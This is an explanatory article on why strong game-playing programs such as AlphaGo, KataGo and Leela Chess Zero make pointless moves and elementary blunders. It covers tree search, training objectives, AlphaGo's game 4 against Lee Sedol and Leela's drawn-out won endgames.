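# Brittle competence in game-playing AI: pointless moves and elementary blunders by strong players

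## How game-playing programs choose moves, and which moves count as pointless

Brittle competence is strong play on average combined with incoherent or losing moves in some situations that a weaker player would handle. There are many examples in game-playing programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Go programs overtook the best professionals about two decades later. Yet strong programs still move pieces back and forth in won positions, give points away, or lose to tricks that a beginner would spot. A pointless move is one that brings the player no closer to its goal, whether or not it loses the game. A game-losing blunder turns a won or drawn position into a worse result. The two can look alike to a spectator, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the program chose the move.

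### From board to move

Many of the strongest Go and chess programs follow the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in the board position and outputs a probability for each move and a single number, the expected result of the game. The part of the network that produces the probabilities is called the policy network, and the part that produces the expected result is called the value network. The program also uses the rules to set the probability of every illegal move to zero.

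AlphaZero chooses its moves with a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) rather than simply playing the move its network gives the highest probability. The search explores promising continuations more often and picks a move from the statistics it gathers. Each round starts at the current position and follows moves already explored until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The program then adds the result to the running average of every move on the path, flipping the sign at each step because one player's gain is the other's loss. Each round adds one visit, and the number of visits before the program plays a move is the usual measure of search effort.

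At each fork on the way down, the program takes the move with the highest score under a formula that *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) and *AlphaViT* (2024) both write out:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, and P is the probability the policy network gives the move, called the prior. N counts visits to the position, n counts visits to the move, and c is a constant that sets how widely the program explores. The second term is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move gets more visits.

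An invented position has three candidate moves after 100 visits. Here c is 1, and values run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

| Move | Prior (P) | Visits (n) | Average value (Q) | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.194 | 0.644 |
| B | 0.30 | 67 | 0.60 | 0.044 | 0.644 |
| C | 0.10 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.250 | 0.650 |

The policy network ranked A first, but the positions after A turned out worse than those after B, so the search shifted its visits to B. Visit 101 would go to C, even though it has the lowest average of the three, because three visits are too few to rule it out. If the search stopped now, the program would play B. In match play, AlphaZero chooses the most-visited move rather than the one with the highest average, since an average over a few visits can be high by chance.

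A program can play very well with few visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the superhuman threshold for a 2023 version of KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, at 64 visits a move.

The prior affects the search more than the table shows. Suppose C had a prior of 0.01 and B one of 0.39, and the program treated unvisited moves as losses, as the one in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* does. If the averages of A and B held steady, C would get its first visit only after about 3,700 others. In the worked examples in *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, Leela Zero, another Go program, instead gives an unvisited move a starting value near that of the position it comes from, so low-prior moves get visited sooner. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives a real example from chess. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, gave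 its highest prior to the wrong move and had still not found the winning sequence after searching more than a million positions.

A search can also go wrong when the priors are fine. Averaging over many positions tends to cancel the value network's errors, as Silver and colleagues point out, but it cannot cancel an error that all those positions share.

### What the designers score

AlphaZero's network starts out with random parameters and improves through self-play, that is, by learning from games against copies of itself. In chess it played 44 million of them, with 800 visits for each move. When a game ends, the rules give a result z of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller (a further small term keeps the parameters from growing too large):

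(z − v)² − π · log p

The first part pulls the predicted result v towards the actual result z. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π, each move's share of the search visits. In the example above, π would be 0.30, 0.67 and 0.03, so the policy network would learn to rate B above A in such positions.

The score depends only on whether the program wins, draws or loses. A win in 20 moves scores +1, and so does a win in 120. The margin of victory doesn't count either, which is why AlphaGo tended to give away points when it was ahead. The length of a game matters only when it leads to a draw. In chess, fifty moves without a capture or pawn move end the game in a draw, and training games were also drawn if they reached a maximum length. A designer who wants faster or larger wins has to include speed or margin in the score.

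### Playing without a search, and playing in text

A program can also choose moves without search, using only its trained network. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network on 15.3 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, a chess engine that relies on deep search. The network predicts a win percentage for each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest percentage. They also ran a tournament in which AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero played both with and without search, so the difference in ratings measures how much search improves their play.

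| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. Each program gains more than 400 points by searching, even compared with the better of its two networks. The searchless network that Ruoss and colleagues trained was rated 2299. Such networks have since improved. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026), the strongest of them, a newer network from the Leela project, plays at the strength of a human master with a single pass through the network.

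A searchless player has no second look. If its first impression of a position is wrong, it plays the wrong move.

A language model instead reads the game so far as text and writes a continuation, one token at a time, that contains a move. Unless someone adds a check, nothing restricts it to legal moves. Ruoss and colleagues left GPT-4 out of their comparison because an earlier test found that it struggled to finish games without making illegal moves. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, from the previous generation, reached a respectable rating of 1755 against other programs on the chess site Lichess.

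Newer language models can write out long reasoning before choosing a move. This can look like a search, but the text need not determine the move. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes language-model agents that noted in their text that a position called for comparing several lines of play, but chose moves that reflected no stable comparison. AlphaZero's visit counts determine its move and can be read afterwards, so they are stronger evidence of how it chose than a language model's written reasons are.

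### Two questions for an odd move

We can classify most of programs' strange moves by whether they lowered the expected result under the program's own objective and whether a weaker human would have avoided them.

A chess program with a king, a queen and a rook against a bare king might have a checkmate in two moves, but slide the rook to the far side of the board, slide it back, and mate eight moves later. A novice would have finished sooner. The detour did not lower the program's score, because the designers scored only the result and the win was certain throughout. Dozens of moves keep the win and all are worth the same +1, so tiny differences in the averages determine which one the program plays. A small penalty for each extra move would probably fix this, but a longer search would not, because the search is already finding what the designers asked for.

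Suppose the same program is a bishop ahead, with most of the pawns locked against each other and one file still open. It pushes a pawn, which gains some space but closes the file, so no piece can get through and the game is a draw. A club player would have kept the file open. The value network gives a 95 per cent chance of winning both before and after the push. The error here is in that estimate rather than in the objective, so a bonus for quick wins would not help. Every position after the push is locked in the same way, so the search keeps averaging the same mistake. To avoid the blunder, the network has to be trained on locked positions, or the search has to run deep enough to reach the fifty-move draw.

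The second example shows that the first question cannot be answered from the program's own evaluation, which did not change when the win disappeared. Answering it requires an outside source. For chess positions with few pieces, this can be an endgame tablebase, a database that gives the correct result for every such position. For other positions and games, it may have to be a complete solution of the game or a much longer search by a stronger program, though such a search can also be wrong.

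Some moves are borderline cases of pointlessness. Ruoss and colleagues found that their searchless chess program was slow to finish won games. In one game it chose a mate in five over a mate in three because both moves fell into the top bracket of its win-percentage scale. The network has no record of its earlier moves, so it might start on a different mate on the next turn. Each such move is harmless by itself, but a longer game leaves more room for mistakes, and the program sometimes drew or even lost from overwhelmingly winning positions. To address this, the team had Stockfish choose the move whenever the program's top five moves all had win percentages above 99 per cent.

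The second question also needs care, because a weaker human will sometimes find a good move by luck. To account for this, Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if no all-knowing observer could pick moments at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over some of the decisions without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The word "consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes accidental benefits of a bad habit. For example, some Go beginners rush to capture stones that the opponent cannot save anyway. This wastes moves but happens to block certain traps, and the beginners lose that protection once they learn to stop doing it.

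A move is an ordinary mistake if it lowers the expected result but no weaker human would have avoided it. Every imperfect player makes such mistakes, and they are not a sign of brittleness.

### Rare positions behind a good average

The pawn push in the second example went wrong because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Self-play produces only the positions that the program's own moves lead to. AlphaZero's designers widened the range by adding random noise to the priors and by choosing training moves at random in proportion to their visit counts. But if locking the pawns never benefits either copy of the program, the value network learns little about locked pawns, even over millions of games.

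The shift to unfamiliar positions can arise without an unusual opponent. Miłosz and colleagues describe an example in chess. The searchless network learned from games played by a searching program, but when it plays on its own, it plays less well and reaches positions that program would not have reached. The researchers then trained the network further on games it played against itself.

Failures of this kind barely show in the usual measures of strength. Suppose a program wins 95 per cent of its games against a pool of opponents, which by the Elo formula puts it about 512 points above them. Suppose it then develops a blind spot that comes up once in 200 games and always makes it lose. An opponent who could steer every game into the blind spot would always win, but against the original pool the program's win rate would fall only to about 94.5 per cent and its lead to about 495 points. That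 17-point drop would be indistinguishable from measurement error in a tournament like that of Ruoss and colleagues, where the margins of error ran from 15 to 25 points.

Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. The same network of Ruoss and colleagues scored 2895 against humans on Lichess and 2299 against bots. They suspect, among other causes, that humans resign in hopeless positions while bots play on, so against humans the network plays fewer of the winning endings in which it makes aimless moves. Claims that a program is superhuman rest largely on averages of this sort. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), about an online strategy game, bases the claim on first place in ten weekly standings, ratings computed from 173,776 games, and the agent's record against the two highest-rated humans. This is good evidence that the agent beats the people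 who play the game, but much weaker evidence of how it would do against an opponent who deliberately searches for its weaknesses.

A program's worst-case performance is its result against the opponent that suits it least, and the only practical way to estimate it is to search for that opponent. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) did this for agents that play a digital card game. Agents that were closely matched head to head differed by 28 points against a learner trained to exploit them, though the size of the gap is uncertain because there was only one training run per defence. In Go, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) found an adversarial policy, an opponent trained to beat one particular program using only legal moves. The paper reports that this policy won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo but lost to amateurs.

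## AlphaGo: points given away when ahead, useless threats when behind

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. At the end, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the higher score wins, whatever the margin. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points, called the komi. The komi was 7.5 points when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the top player of the previous decade, by four games to one, according to Google's diary of the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). The half point rules out ties. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, Wu (2019) notes that nearly every intersection ends up with one player or the other, so the final difference changes in steps of 2. With a komi of 7.5, White can therefore win by 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 points and so on.

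### Winning by half a point

AlphaGo often won by the smallest possible margin after leading by more. Michael Redmond, an American professional who commented on many of its games, first complained about this habit in Master, a version that played 60 games against top human players in early 2017. Master was ahead early in almost all of them, but Redmond said in the American Go E-Journal's *Redmond’s AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017) that it had "a disturbing habit of losing several points in the endgame".

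After AlphaGo beat the world champion Ke Jie in May 2017, DeepMind released 50 games that the program had played against itself. Redmond found the style of play much changed, but he kept seeing narrow wins. With about 20 moves left, the winning side might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points, then play enough loose moves to finish half a point ahead. These moves never changed the result. In July 2020, he introduced his commentary on game 44 with the words "a half point difference of course" (American Go E-Journal, *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries*, 2020).

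Larger losses of points may have a different cause. In the tenth self-play game, White had given up about 20 points by move 121, but the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 10 (Part 2)* (2017) describes an unexpected trade and a battle among ten groups of stones in that part of the game, so White may have got something in return.

### Safety or indifference

The program may have given up points to make its win safer. Suppose White can choose between a move that wins by 6.5 points unless a fight goes wrong, which happens 3 times in 100, and a move that avoids the fight and always wins by half a point. A program that maximizes its win probability chooses the second move, because it wins with probability 1.00 instead of 0.97. A human who only wanted to win would do the same. Redmond saw some of this in Master, which was good at simplifying complicated positions. In the American Go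 E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017), he described Master as "closing up shop" when its evaluation favoured it.

That can explain a move that gives up points only if the move raises the chance of winning. Twenty moves from the end of a quiet game, there is often no fight left to avoid, and the program is certain to win whether it gives up the points or keeps them. Redmond explained these cases by saying that the program's objective is to win, regardless of the margin.

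Indifference explains why the program doesn't avoid a loose move, but we need to look at the search to see why it would prefer one. Suppose White leads by 2.5 points and has two candidate moves. The tight move keeps the full lead, while the loose move gives Black one intersection and leaves White ahead by 0.5. The policy network gives the loose move a prior of 0.6 and the tight move 0.4. Values run from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), the exploration constant c is 1.1, as in KataGo, and the search makes 1,000 visits.

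Both moves win, so their average values are about equal. In that case, as Wu points out, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the priors. The loose move gets about 600 visits and the tight move about 400, and the program plays the loose move. To draw level at 500 visits each, the tight move would need an average value higher by

1.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) × √1000 / 501 ≈ 0.014

This is 0.7 percentage points of win probability. If the loose move already wins 99.5 per cent of the time, another move can be better by at most 0.5 points. With 100,000 visits, a difference of 0.07 points would be enough, but if both moves really win, their true win probabilities are equal.

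In a self-play game, the side that is certain to lose is just as indifferent to the margin, so its slips should sometimes make the lead grow. If leads mostly shrink, indifference is not the whole explanation, and the priors probably favour solid moves that give up a point, perhaps because such moves did make the win safer in earlier positions with more at stake. The program would then keep playing them after the win was secure. Redmond's remarks are a commentator's impressions rather than a count, so it is hard to say more.

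### When the lost points matter

Giving points away is harmless only if the program has correctly estimated that it can win without them. In the 2017 forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, Spight and Novack disagreed about whether humans could criticize such moves. Novack argued that maximizing the probability of winning is the correct way to play, and that humans count points only because they cannot calculate that probability. Spight replied that programs cannot calculate it either. They only estimate it, and the estimate depends on how their networks and simulated games happen to work.

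David Wu, who later wrote KataGo, thought both were right. He said that when Zen and similar Go programs were at the level of strong amateurs, they had lost games by misjudging one part of the board, concluding that they were well ahead, and giving up points elsewhere until the misjudged area decided the game. Another participant said that this still happened at professional level. Zen had led Park Junghwan, one of the world's best players, by about the value of the komi. It lost part of its lead and then mistook some dead stones for living ones. A mismatch between Chinese and Japanese scoring rules added to its trouble.

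Wu concluded that programmers did not need to fix the silly endgame moves, because these lose a game only when the program also misjudges the position. A program that judged the position correctly would keep the points it needed. He added that, in programmers' experience, maximizing the chance of winning produces much stronger play than maximizing the expected margin. Robert Jasiek, another participant, disagreed, arguing that some misjudgements will always remain, so the program should keep every point it can as a reserve. His example of a misjudgement was AlphaGo's move 79 in its fourth game against Lee Sedol.

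### Game 4 against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo had won the first three games. In the fourth, on 13 March 2016, it played Black and had a strong position for the first half of the game. At move 78, Lee wedged a stone between Black's stones in the middle of the board. An AlphaGo researcher told the University of Toronto that the program had estimated the chance of this move at one in ten thousand.

AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes tweets from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said that the output of the value network, which evaluates positions, was around 70 per cent at move 79 and did not dive until move 87. Lee won by resignation after 180 moves.

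Commentators called move 78 brilliant, but *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond went over the game and was convinced by the next day that the move didn't work. However, a participant in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* had heard that the top professionals Gu Li and Ke Jie had both found continuations that favoured Lee. Later computer analysis supports Redmond. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo still puts Black comfortably ahead after move 78. KataGo can be wrong too, but this makes it likely that move 79 was a game-losing blunder. Even so, move 79 is not a clear case of brittle competence, because strong professionals had trouble working out the position even after the game, and a weaker player would hardly have found the right reply reliably.

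Some of the moves that followed are a better example. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo, lists moves 87 and 161 among several threats that Lee could easily refute. Each exchange cost Black points or at least future opportunities. Kierulf compares this part of AlphaGo's play to that of a kyu player, an amateur below the expert ranks. The threats probably did not change the result, since Black was already doing badly, but they made it harder for Black to profit from any later mistake by Lee.

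### How averaging makes a failed threat look useful

Kierulf blames the way the tree search combines its results. Suppose AlphaGo is behind and a quiet move gives it a 20 per cent chance of winning. If it makes a threat instead, its chance falls to 17 per cent if White answers correctly, because the exchange worsens its position, but rises to 90 per cent if White ignores the threat.

The search looks at the threat and soon finds White's correct answer. It also spends some visits on other replies, because its formula never rules a move out completely, and AlphaGo does very well after those. If 95 visits in 100 go to the correct answer and 5 go to replies that ignore the threat, the average is

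0.95 × 0.17 + 0.05 × 0.90 ≈ 0.207

The threat now looks slightly better than the quiet move, so AlphaGo plays it. White answers correctly, with the reply the search had already found, and AlphaGo's chance of winning drops to 17 per cent. Kierulf objects that averaging treats White's reply as a matter of chance, when it is a decision. He suggests using minimax for such positions, which would give the threat its value after White's best reply, here 0.17. But minimax loses the protection that averaging offers against random errors in the value network.

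The averaging effect should also fade as the search gets longer. In this example, the threat looks better only while more than about 4 per cent of the visits go to bad replies. Suppose the policy network gives a prior of 0.5 to the correct reply and 0.5 to one that ignores the threat. With c at 1, the search formula gives the bad reply about 5 of the first 100 visits, but only about 20 of the first 1,000. By then, the threat's average has fallen to about 0.185 and the quiet move looks better again. A program that makes very many visits should therefore reject a simple threat at the top of its search tree.

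Kierulf's account is more plausible for threats further down the tree, where the search has made only a few visits. The 2016 version of AlphaGo also had a second source of error, because it evaluated positions with playouts as well as its value network. Playouts are fast simulated games that continue to the end with partly random moves. In the 2017 thread, Wu compared the play in such games to that of drunk amateurs playing at high speed. Play like that often leaves threats unanswered. Kierulf thinks the value network would have correctly rated Black's position as worse after the exchange, but that the program had no way to determine when to favor the network over the playouts. He inferred this from the moves and the program's general design, not from AlphaGo's search records, so it remains a reasonable guess.

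### The horizon effect and DeepMind's explanations

Hans Berliner, a chess programmer, described a similar problem in the 1970s and named it the horizon effect. Chess programs of the time looked a fixed number of moves ahead. A program that was bound to lose a bishop might sacrifice a pawn that the opponent had to deal with first, which pushed the loss of the bishop beyond the last move the program examined. The program then evaluated the position as if it had lost only a pawn. On the next turn it might sacrifice another pawn, and in the end it lost the bishop anyway.

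AlphaGo's failed threats look much the same: they force a reply, give something up and don't solve the problem. In Kierulf's account the cause is different, because the program does find the refutation but gives it too little weight. Both causes could still have contributed in game 4. AlphaGo's tree search has no fixed horizon, but each threat and reply pushes the bad outcome two moves deeper, where the search makes fewer visits.

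"We're not sure what happened yet," DeepMind's Hassabis said after the game, according to Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*, and he called the loss very valuable. In June 2016, DeepMind's Aja Huang offered two possible causes in a talk at Leiden University. According to the text of his slide in wineandgolover's forum thread, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, one was a horizon effect, with the answer too deep in the tree. The other was a weak value network, with too few similar positions in the training set, which would be distribution shift.

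According to the slide, the latest version had fixed the problem, and one person on the thread who watched a recording gathered that DeepMind had mostly just trained the program more. That doesn't identify the cause, because more training improves both the value network and the priors, and better priors help the search reach the right answer sooner. Both of Huang's explanations concern move 79, which AlphaGo played while its estimated chance of winning was still around 70 per cent, so they don't account for the threats it made after the estimate had fallen.

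In game 5, AlphaGo played an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that looked just as bad, because it left a group of AlphaGo's own stones dead. The professional Fan Hui describes it in *Challenge Match*, a commentary that DeepMind published (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016). He checked the program's data and found that, unlike in game 4, AlphaGo was not confused, since its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. The dead stones made a strong move possible elsewhere, and by move 68 the estimate was above 70 per cent. Fan still called the exchange foolish by human standards and thought AlphaGo might have missed a chance to decide the game. The steady estimate is weak evidence that the exchange was sound, because AlphaGo's estimate had also stayed high right after its mistake in game 4. The rest of the game is better evidence, since Lee never caught up and resigned at move 280.

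### Changing the komi inside the program

Win probability is a poor guide to good moves when a program is far ahead or far behind, because losing a point then hardly changes it. Suppose the final margin follows a bell curve around the program's estimate, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A player who is 6 points behind has a 2.3 per cent chance of winning, and losing another point reduces that to 1.0 per cent. Small errors in the evaluation can easily hide a difference of 1.3 percentage points.

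One remedy is to have the program calculate with a false komi. If it adds 6 points to its own score, its estimated chance of winning becomes 50 per cent, and losing a point lowers that to 37 per cent, a drop ten times as large as with the real komi. Kierulf describes this method for a program that is behind. The program plays moves that would win with the false komi, so it actually loses by only a few points and is well placed to profit if the opponent slips. SmartGo uses the method, and Kierulf says it also leads to more reasonable moves in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones. A program that is ahead could in principle subtract points from its own score instead.

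Kierulf doubted that this would work for AlphaGo. As he understood it, DeepMind had trained the value network to estimate which side was winning, not by how many points, so it could not do so for a different komi. KataGo doesn't have this limitation, because its network receives the komi as an input and Wu varied the komi during training. It was usually within a few points of 7, but in 5 per cent of games he drew it from a much wider range.

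### KataGo's score term

Wu also changed the objective itself. KataGo's search maximizes a utility that depends on the final margin x, which is positive for a win and negative for a loss:

utility = sign(x) + w × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term rewards points, where b is the width of the board, w is a weight that Wu set at 0.5 and lowered to 0.4 after two days of training, and x₀ is the average margin the network predicts at the start of each search. The arctangent is steepest near zero and flattens on both sides, so on a full-sized board, a gain of 40 points over the prediction is worth only about 11 times as much as a gain of 2. This encourages the program to pick up simple, likely points but gives it little reason to gamble on large, unlikely gains.

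In the earlier example, White leads by 2.5 points, and the loose move reduces the lead to 0.5. Assume the network predicts both results exactly and x₀ is 2.5. The tight move gets a score term of 0. The loose move gets

0.4 × (2/π) × arctan(−2/19) ≈ −0.027

The tight move needed an advantage of 0.014 to draw level and now has nearly twice that. It gets about 590 of the 1,000 visits, and the program plays it.

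A utility of 0.027 is equivalent to 1.3 percentage points of win probability, so KataGo would choose a move that finished two points better even if it raised the risk of losing by that much. Wu had written in 2017 that programs were stronger when they maximized the chance of winning, and he did not add the term to make KataGo stronger in even games. He said he added it to make the program more useful for handicap games and for people analysing their own games.

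The score term also helps only slightly against failed threats. In the earlier example, averaging gave the threat an advantage of 0.013 on KataGo's scale. Suppose Black loses 2 points if White answers the threat correctly and gains 20 if White ignores it. The score term for the threat then averages about −0.015, just enough to make the quiet move look better. The penalty is small because the program averages the score over the same bad replies.

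### KataGo against a perfect opponent

For some Go endgames, an exact solver can show whether a move that gives up a point keeps the win. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses a solver that divides the board into independent areas, works out the value of each and combines these values into the correct result for the whole position. It can solve puzzles whose solutions are more than 60 moves long.

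They started with 22 problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake loses the game. They also used modified versions with clearer borders between the local areas, 126 positions from perfectly played continuations of nine of these, and 371 positions derived from problem C.11. They tested a strong and a weak KataGo network, first without search and then with 100 visits per move, and averaged five runs. The table shows the percentage of correct moves.

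| Puzzles | Positions | Weak network alone | Strong network alone | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 40.0 | 58.2 | 43.6 | 73.6 |
| Modified | 22 | 35.5 | 61.8 | 40.9 | 77.3 |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 98.3 |
| From C.11 | 371 | 95.8 | 99.6 | 97.4 | 99.7 |

The last two sets are easier because many of the positions have between 4 and 10 winning moves. Even so, small error rates add up over a game. When the strong network, using 500 visits a move, played against the solver, it held on to the win in 90.8 per cent of the games that started from the perfect-game positions and in every game from the C.11 set. The study does not compare KataGo with human players, so it measures how far KataGo is from perfect play, not whether a weaker player would have done better.

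Husna and Müller also checked whether KataGo chose the locally most valuable move when one move was at least as good as all others whatever the rest of the board looked like. In 345 such positions from the C.11 set, the strong network with 100 visits always chose a correct move, but it chose the most valuable one only 73.8 per cent of the time. They suggest that KataGo looks for any win and is less sensitive to small differences between moves. Spight had noticed AlphaGo doing the same in game 5 against Lee, when it played move 264, worth 1 point, although another move was worth 1.25. AlphaGo still won and may not even have lost a point by this choice, but it could have lost the game if the stones elsewhere on the board had been different.

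More search did not always help. Husna and Müller doubled the search limit ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily but solved only about 60 per cent of the original and modified problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. In problem C.3, the only winning move was K1, but after 25,600 visits almost all of the search went to F11, which loses. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed below 40 per cent for every move, including K1.

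KataGo went wrong differently in the modified version of C.11, where a longer search led it away from a winning move. After a small search of 1,600 visits, it chose P9, one of four winning moves. With more search, the value of P9 fell again and KataGo switched to C5, which loses. It gave high estimates to winning and losing moves alike and treated them as nearly equal, much as AlphaGo did with its loose endgame moves, but here a one-point difference decided the game.

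KataGo's score term could not prevent this, because it penalizes a lost point only if the network predicts the loss. Husna and Müller report that many of the mistakes came in simple endgames with long corridors of similar value. The network had not learned the relative values of moves in these corridors, and it often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less.

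## Leela Chess Zero: won endgames dragged out towards the fifty-move limit

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess program that volunteers trained with AlphaZero's method. Its basic training score is the same as AlphaZero's and doesn't reward winning in fewer moves, just as AlphaGo's didn't reward winning by a larger margin. As a result, Leela has sometimes taken more than a hundred moves in the endgame to beat an opponent with almost no pieces left.

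### The game of 8 May 2020

Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess program OliThink, posted an extreme case in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*. Leela played White against Stockfish 11 on his laptop, which had an external graphics card, with three minutes per side for every 40 moves. Brausch judged the game won from about move 40, when both programs put White ahead by the equivalent of nearly three pawns, but checkmate did not come until move 192.

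By move 55 Leela had captured Black's last pawn and had a knight and three pawns against a bishop. A club player would have pushed the pawns, with the king and knight in support, until one promoted. Leela moved its knight and king around for 17 moves before it moved a pawn. At move 93 Stockfish's search found that White could force mate within 26 moves, but Leela took another 99.

Some of the moves in between gave material away. At move 107 Leela pushed a pawn to a square where Black's bishop could take it for nothing. At move 122 it promoted another pawn to a queen, which the bishop captured, and Leela recaptured. This was a sensible trade because it left Black with a bare king. At move 135 Leela promoted its last pawn to a rook (135.e8=R), although a queen can make every move a rook can and more. At move 143 it moved the rook away from the knight it was protecting, and the black king took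 the knight (143...Kxe5).

Leela now had a king and rook against a lone king, an ending that perfect play wins in at most 16 moves. Instead, Leela's king went from the right side of the board to the left edge, back towards the middle, to the edge again and then up to the far corner, while the rook moved between safe squares. The king started towards Black's king only around move 176. Leela gave mate with the rook on its 49th move after the capture.

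Stockfish reported a forced mate against itself at almost every move from 93 on, so the only risk from these detours was a draw under the fifty-move rule.

### The fifty-move rule

Under the fifty-move rule, a game can be drawn once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Chess programs therefore count to 100, adding one for each move by either side and going back to zero after any capture or pawn move.

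The fifty-move rule limits how long a program can play aimlessly. Each of the 16 pawns can move at most six times, and 30 pieces can be captured, so at most 126 moves in a game can reset the count, and the game cannot last much beyond 6,300 moves. As long as Leela had pawns, it could restart the count by pushing one, even if the move was otherwise useless. After move 143 there were no pawns, and the only piece left to capture was Leela's own rook. Leela had to give mate by move 193 to avoid a draw, and it did so with one move to spare.

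The network receives the count as part of its input, and Leela's evaluation fell as the limit came closer. It went from +69.56 at move 144 to +6.95 at move 183, although the pieces on the board had not changed. These numbers are a stretched version of the expected result q, which runs from −1 to +1. The next version of the program used this conversion:

evaluation in hundredths of a pawn = 90 × tan(1.5638 × q)

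This formula converts the two evaluations to expected results of about 0.996 and 0.92. Since Leela could hardly lose, the estimated chance of a draw had risen from under half a per cent to about 8 per cent. These figures are approximate, because the version in Brausch's game used an older formula. At move 186 the evaluation jumped to +128.00, the top of the scale, presumably because the search had found a forced mate.

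The fifty-move rule eventually forces Leela to make progress. Far from the limit, an aimless move and a useful one both lead to a win. Near the limit, some of the positions after an aimless move are draws, so its average value drops and the search gives more visits to the useful move. Brausch noticed the same pattern in won endgames, where Leela gave pieces away and played well only when the limit was close. A language model may also fail to finish a won game, but it has no such search to correct its play.

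Even perfect play can look roundabout under the fifty-move rule. Lichess explains in *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* that the widely used Syzygy tablebases give the fastest way to a winning capture, a pawn move or mate, rather than the fastest mate. A player who followed them would never throw away a win but might take longer than necessary to mate.

### What a discount would change

Under Leela's basic objective, a mate in 5 and a mate in 50 are both worth 1. Many learning systems instead multiply the reward by a discount factor for each step it takes to reach it. With a factor of 0.99 per move, the two mates are worth

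0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95 and 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The program would now have a reason to choose the shorter mate. The losing side would also have a reason to hold out, because a later loss carries a smaller penalty.

But a discount also affects decisions unrelated to drifting. Suppose a program can choose between a certain mate in 50 and a risky line that mates in 5 with a probability of 65 per cent and otherwise draws. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, the risky line is worth 0.65 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62 and the certain win about 0.61, so the program would gamble. With a factor of 0.999, the mate in 5 is worth 0.995 and the mate in 50 is worth 0.951, so the program would gamble only if the risky line succeeded more than 95.6 per cent of the time. However, each wasted move would then lower the value of the position by only about a thousandth of a win, and a small difference in the priors could outweigh that.

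Self-play does little to stop the engine dragging out won endgames if it has no preference for faster wins. As with AlphaGo's loose endgame moves, when several moves win equally well, the search visits follow the policy network's priors, and the network then trains on those visits. If the network initially favours a useless king move in a won position, this loop does not push it towards the quicker win.

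### Predicting the number of moves left

Leela's developers announced a different remedy on 2 May 2020, in Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released*. They gave the network another output, the "moves left head", which predicts how much longer the game will last. They hoped it would steer the search towards shorter wins and reduce "shuffling", their word for aimless moves. They also planned to use it in training games, so that the policy network would learn to avoid shuffling by itself. Brausch played his game six days later, but with the previous version.

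The search uses the prediction to adjust each move's score slightly, favouring shorter games when Leela is winning and longer ones when it is losing. Suppose two moves both have an expected result of 0.99, but the network predicts 20 more moves after one and 60 after the other. If each move saved adds 0.0005 to the score (an invented figure), the quicker win scores 0.02 higher. That outweighs a prior of 0.4 against the slower move's 0.6, because with c at 1 and 1,000 visits in total, the quicker move needs an advantage of only about 0.013 to get as many visits as the slower one.

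The bonus works much like KataGo's score term. It has an upper limit and leaves the estimate of the result unchanged, so it cannot justify a large gamble as a strong discount can. But it depends on the network's predictions, so if the network predicted that the game would last another 60 moves whichever legal move was played, the bonus would not help the search choose.

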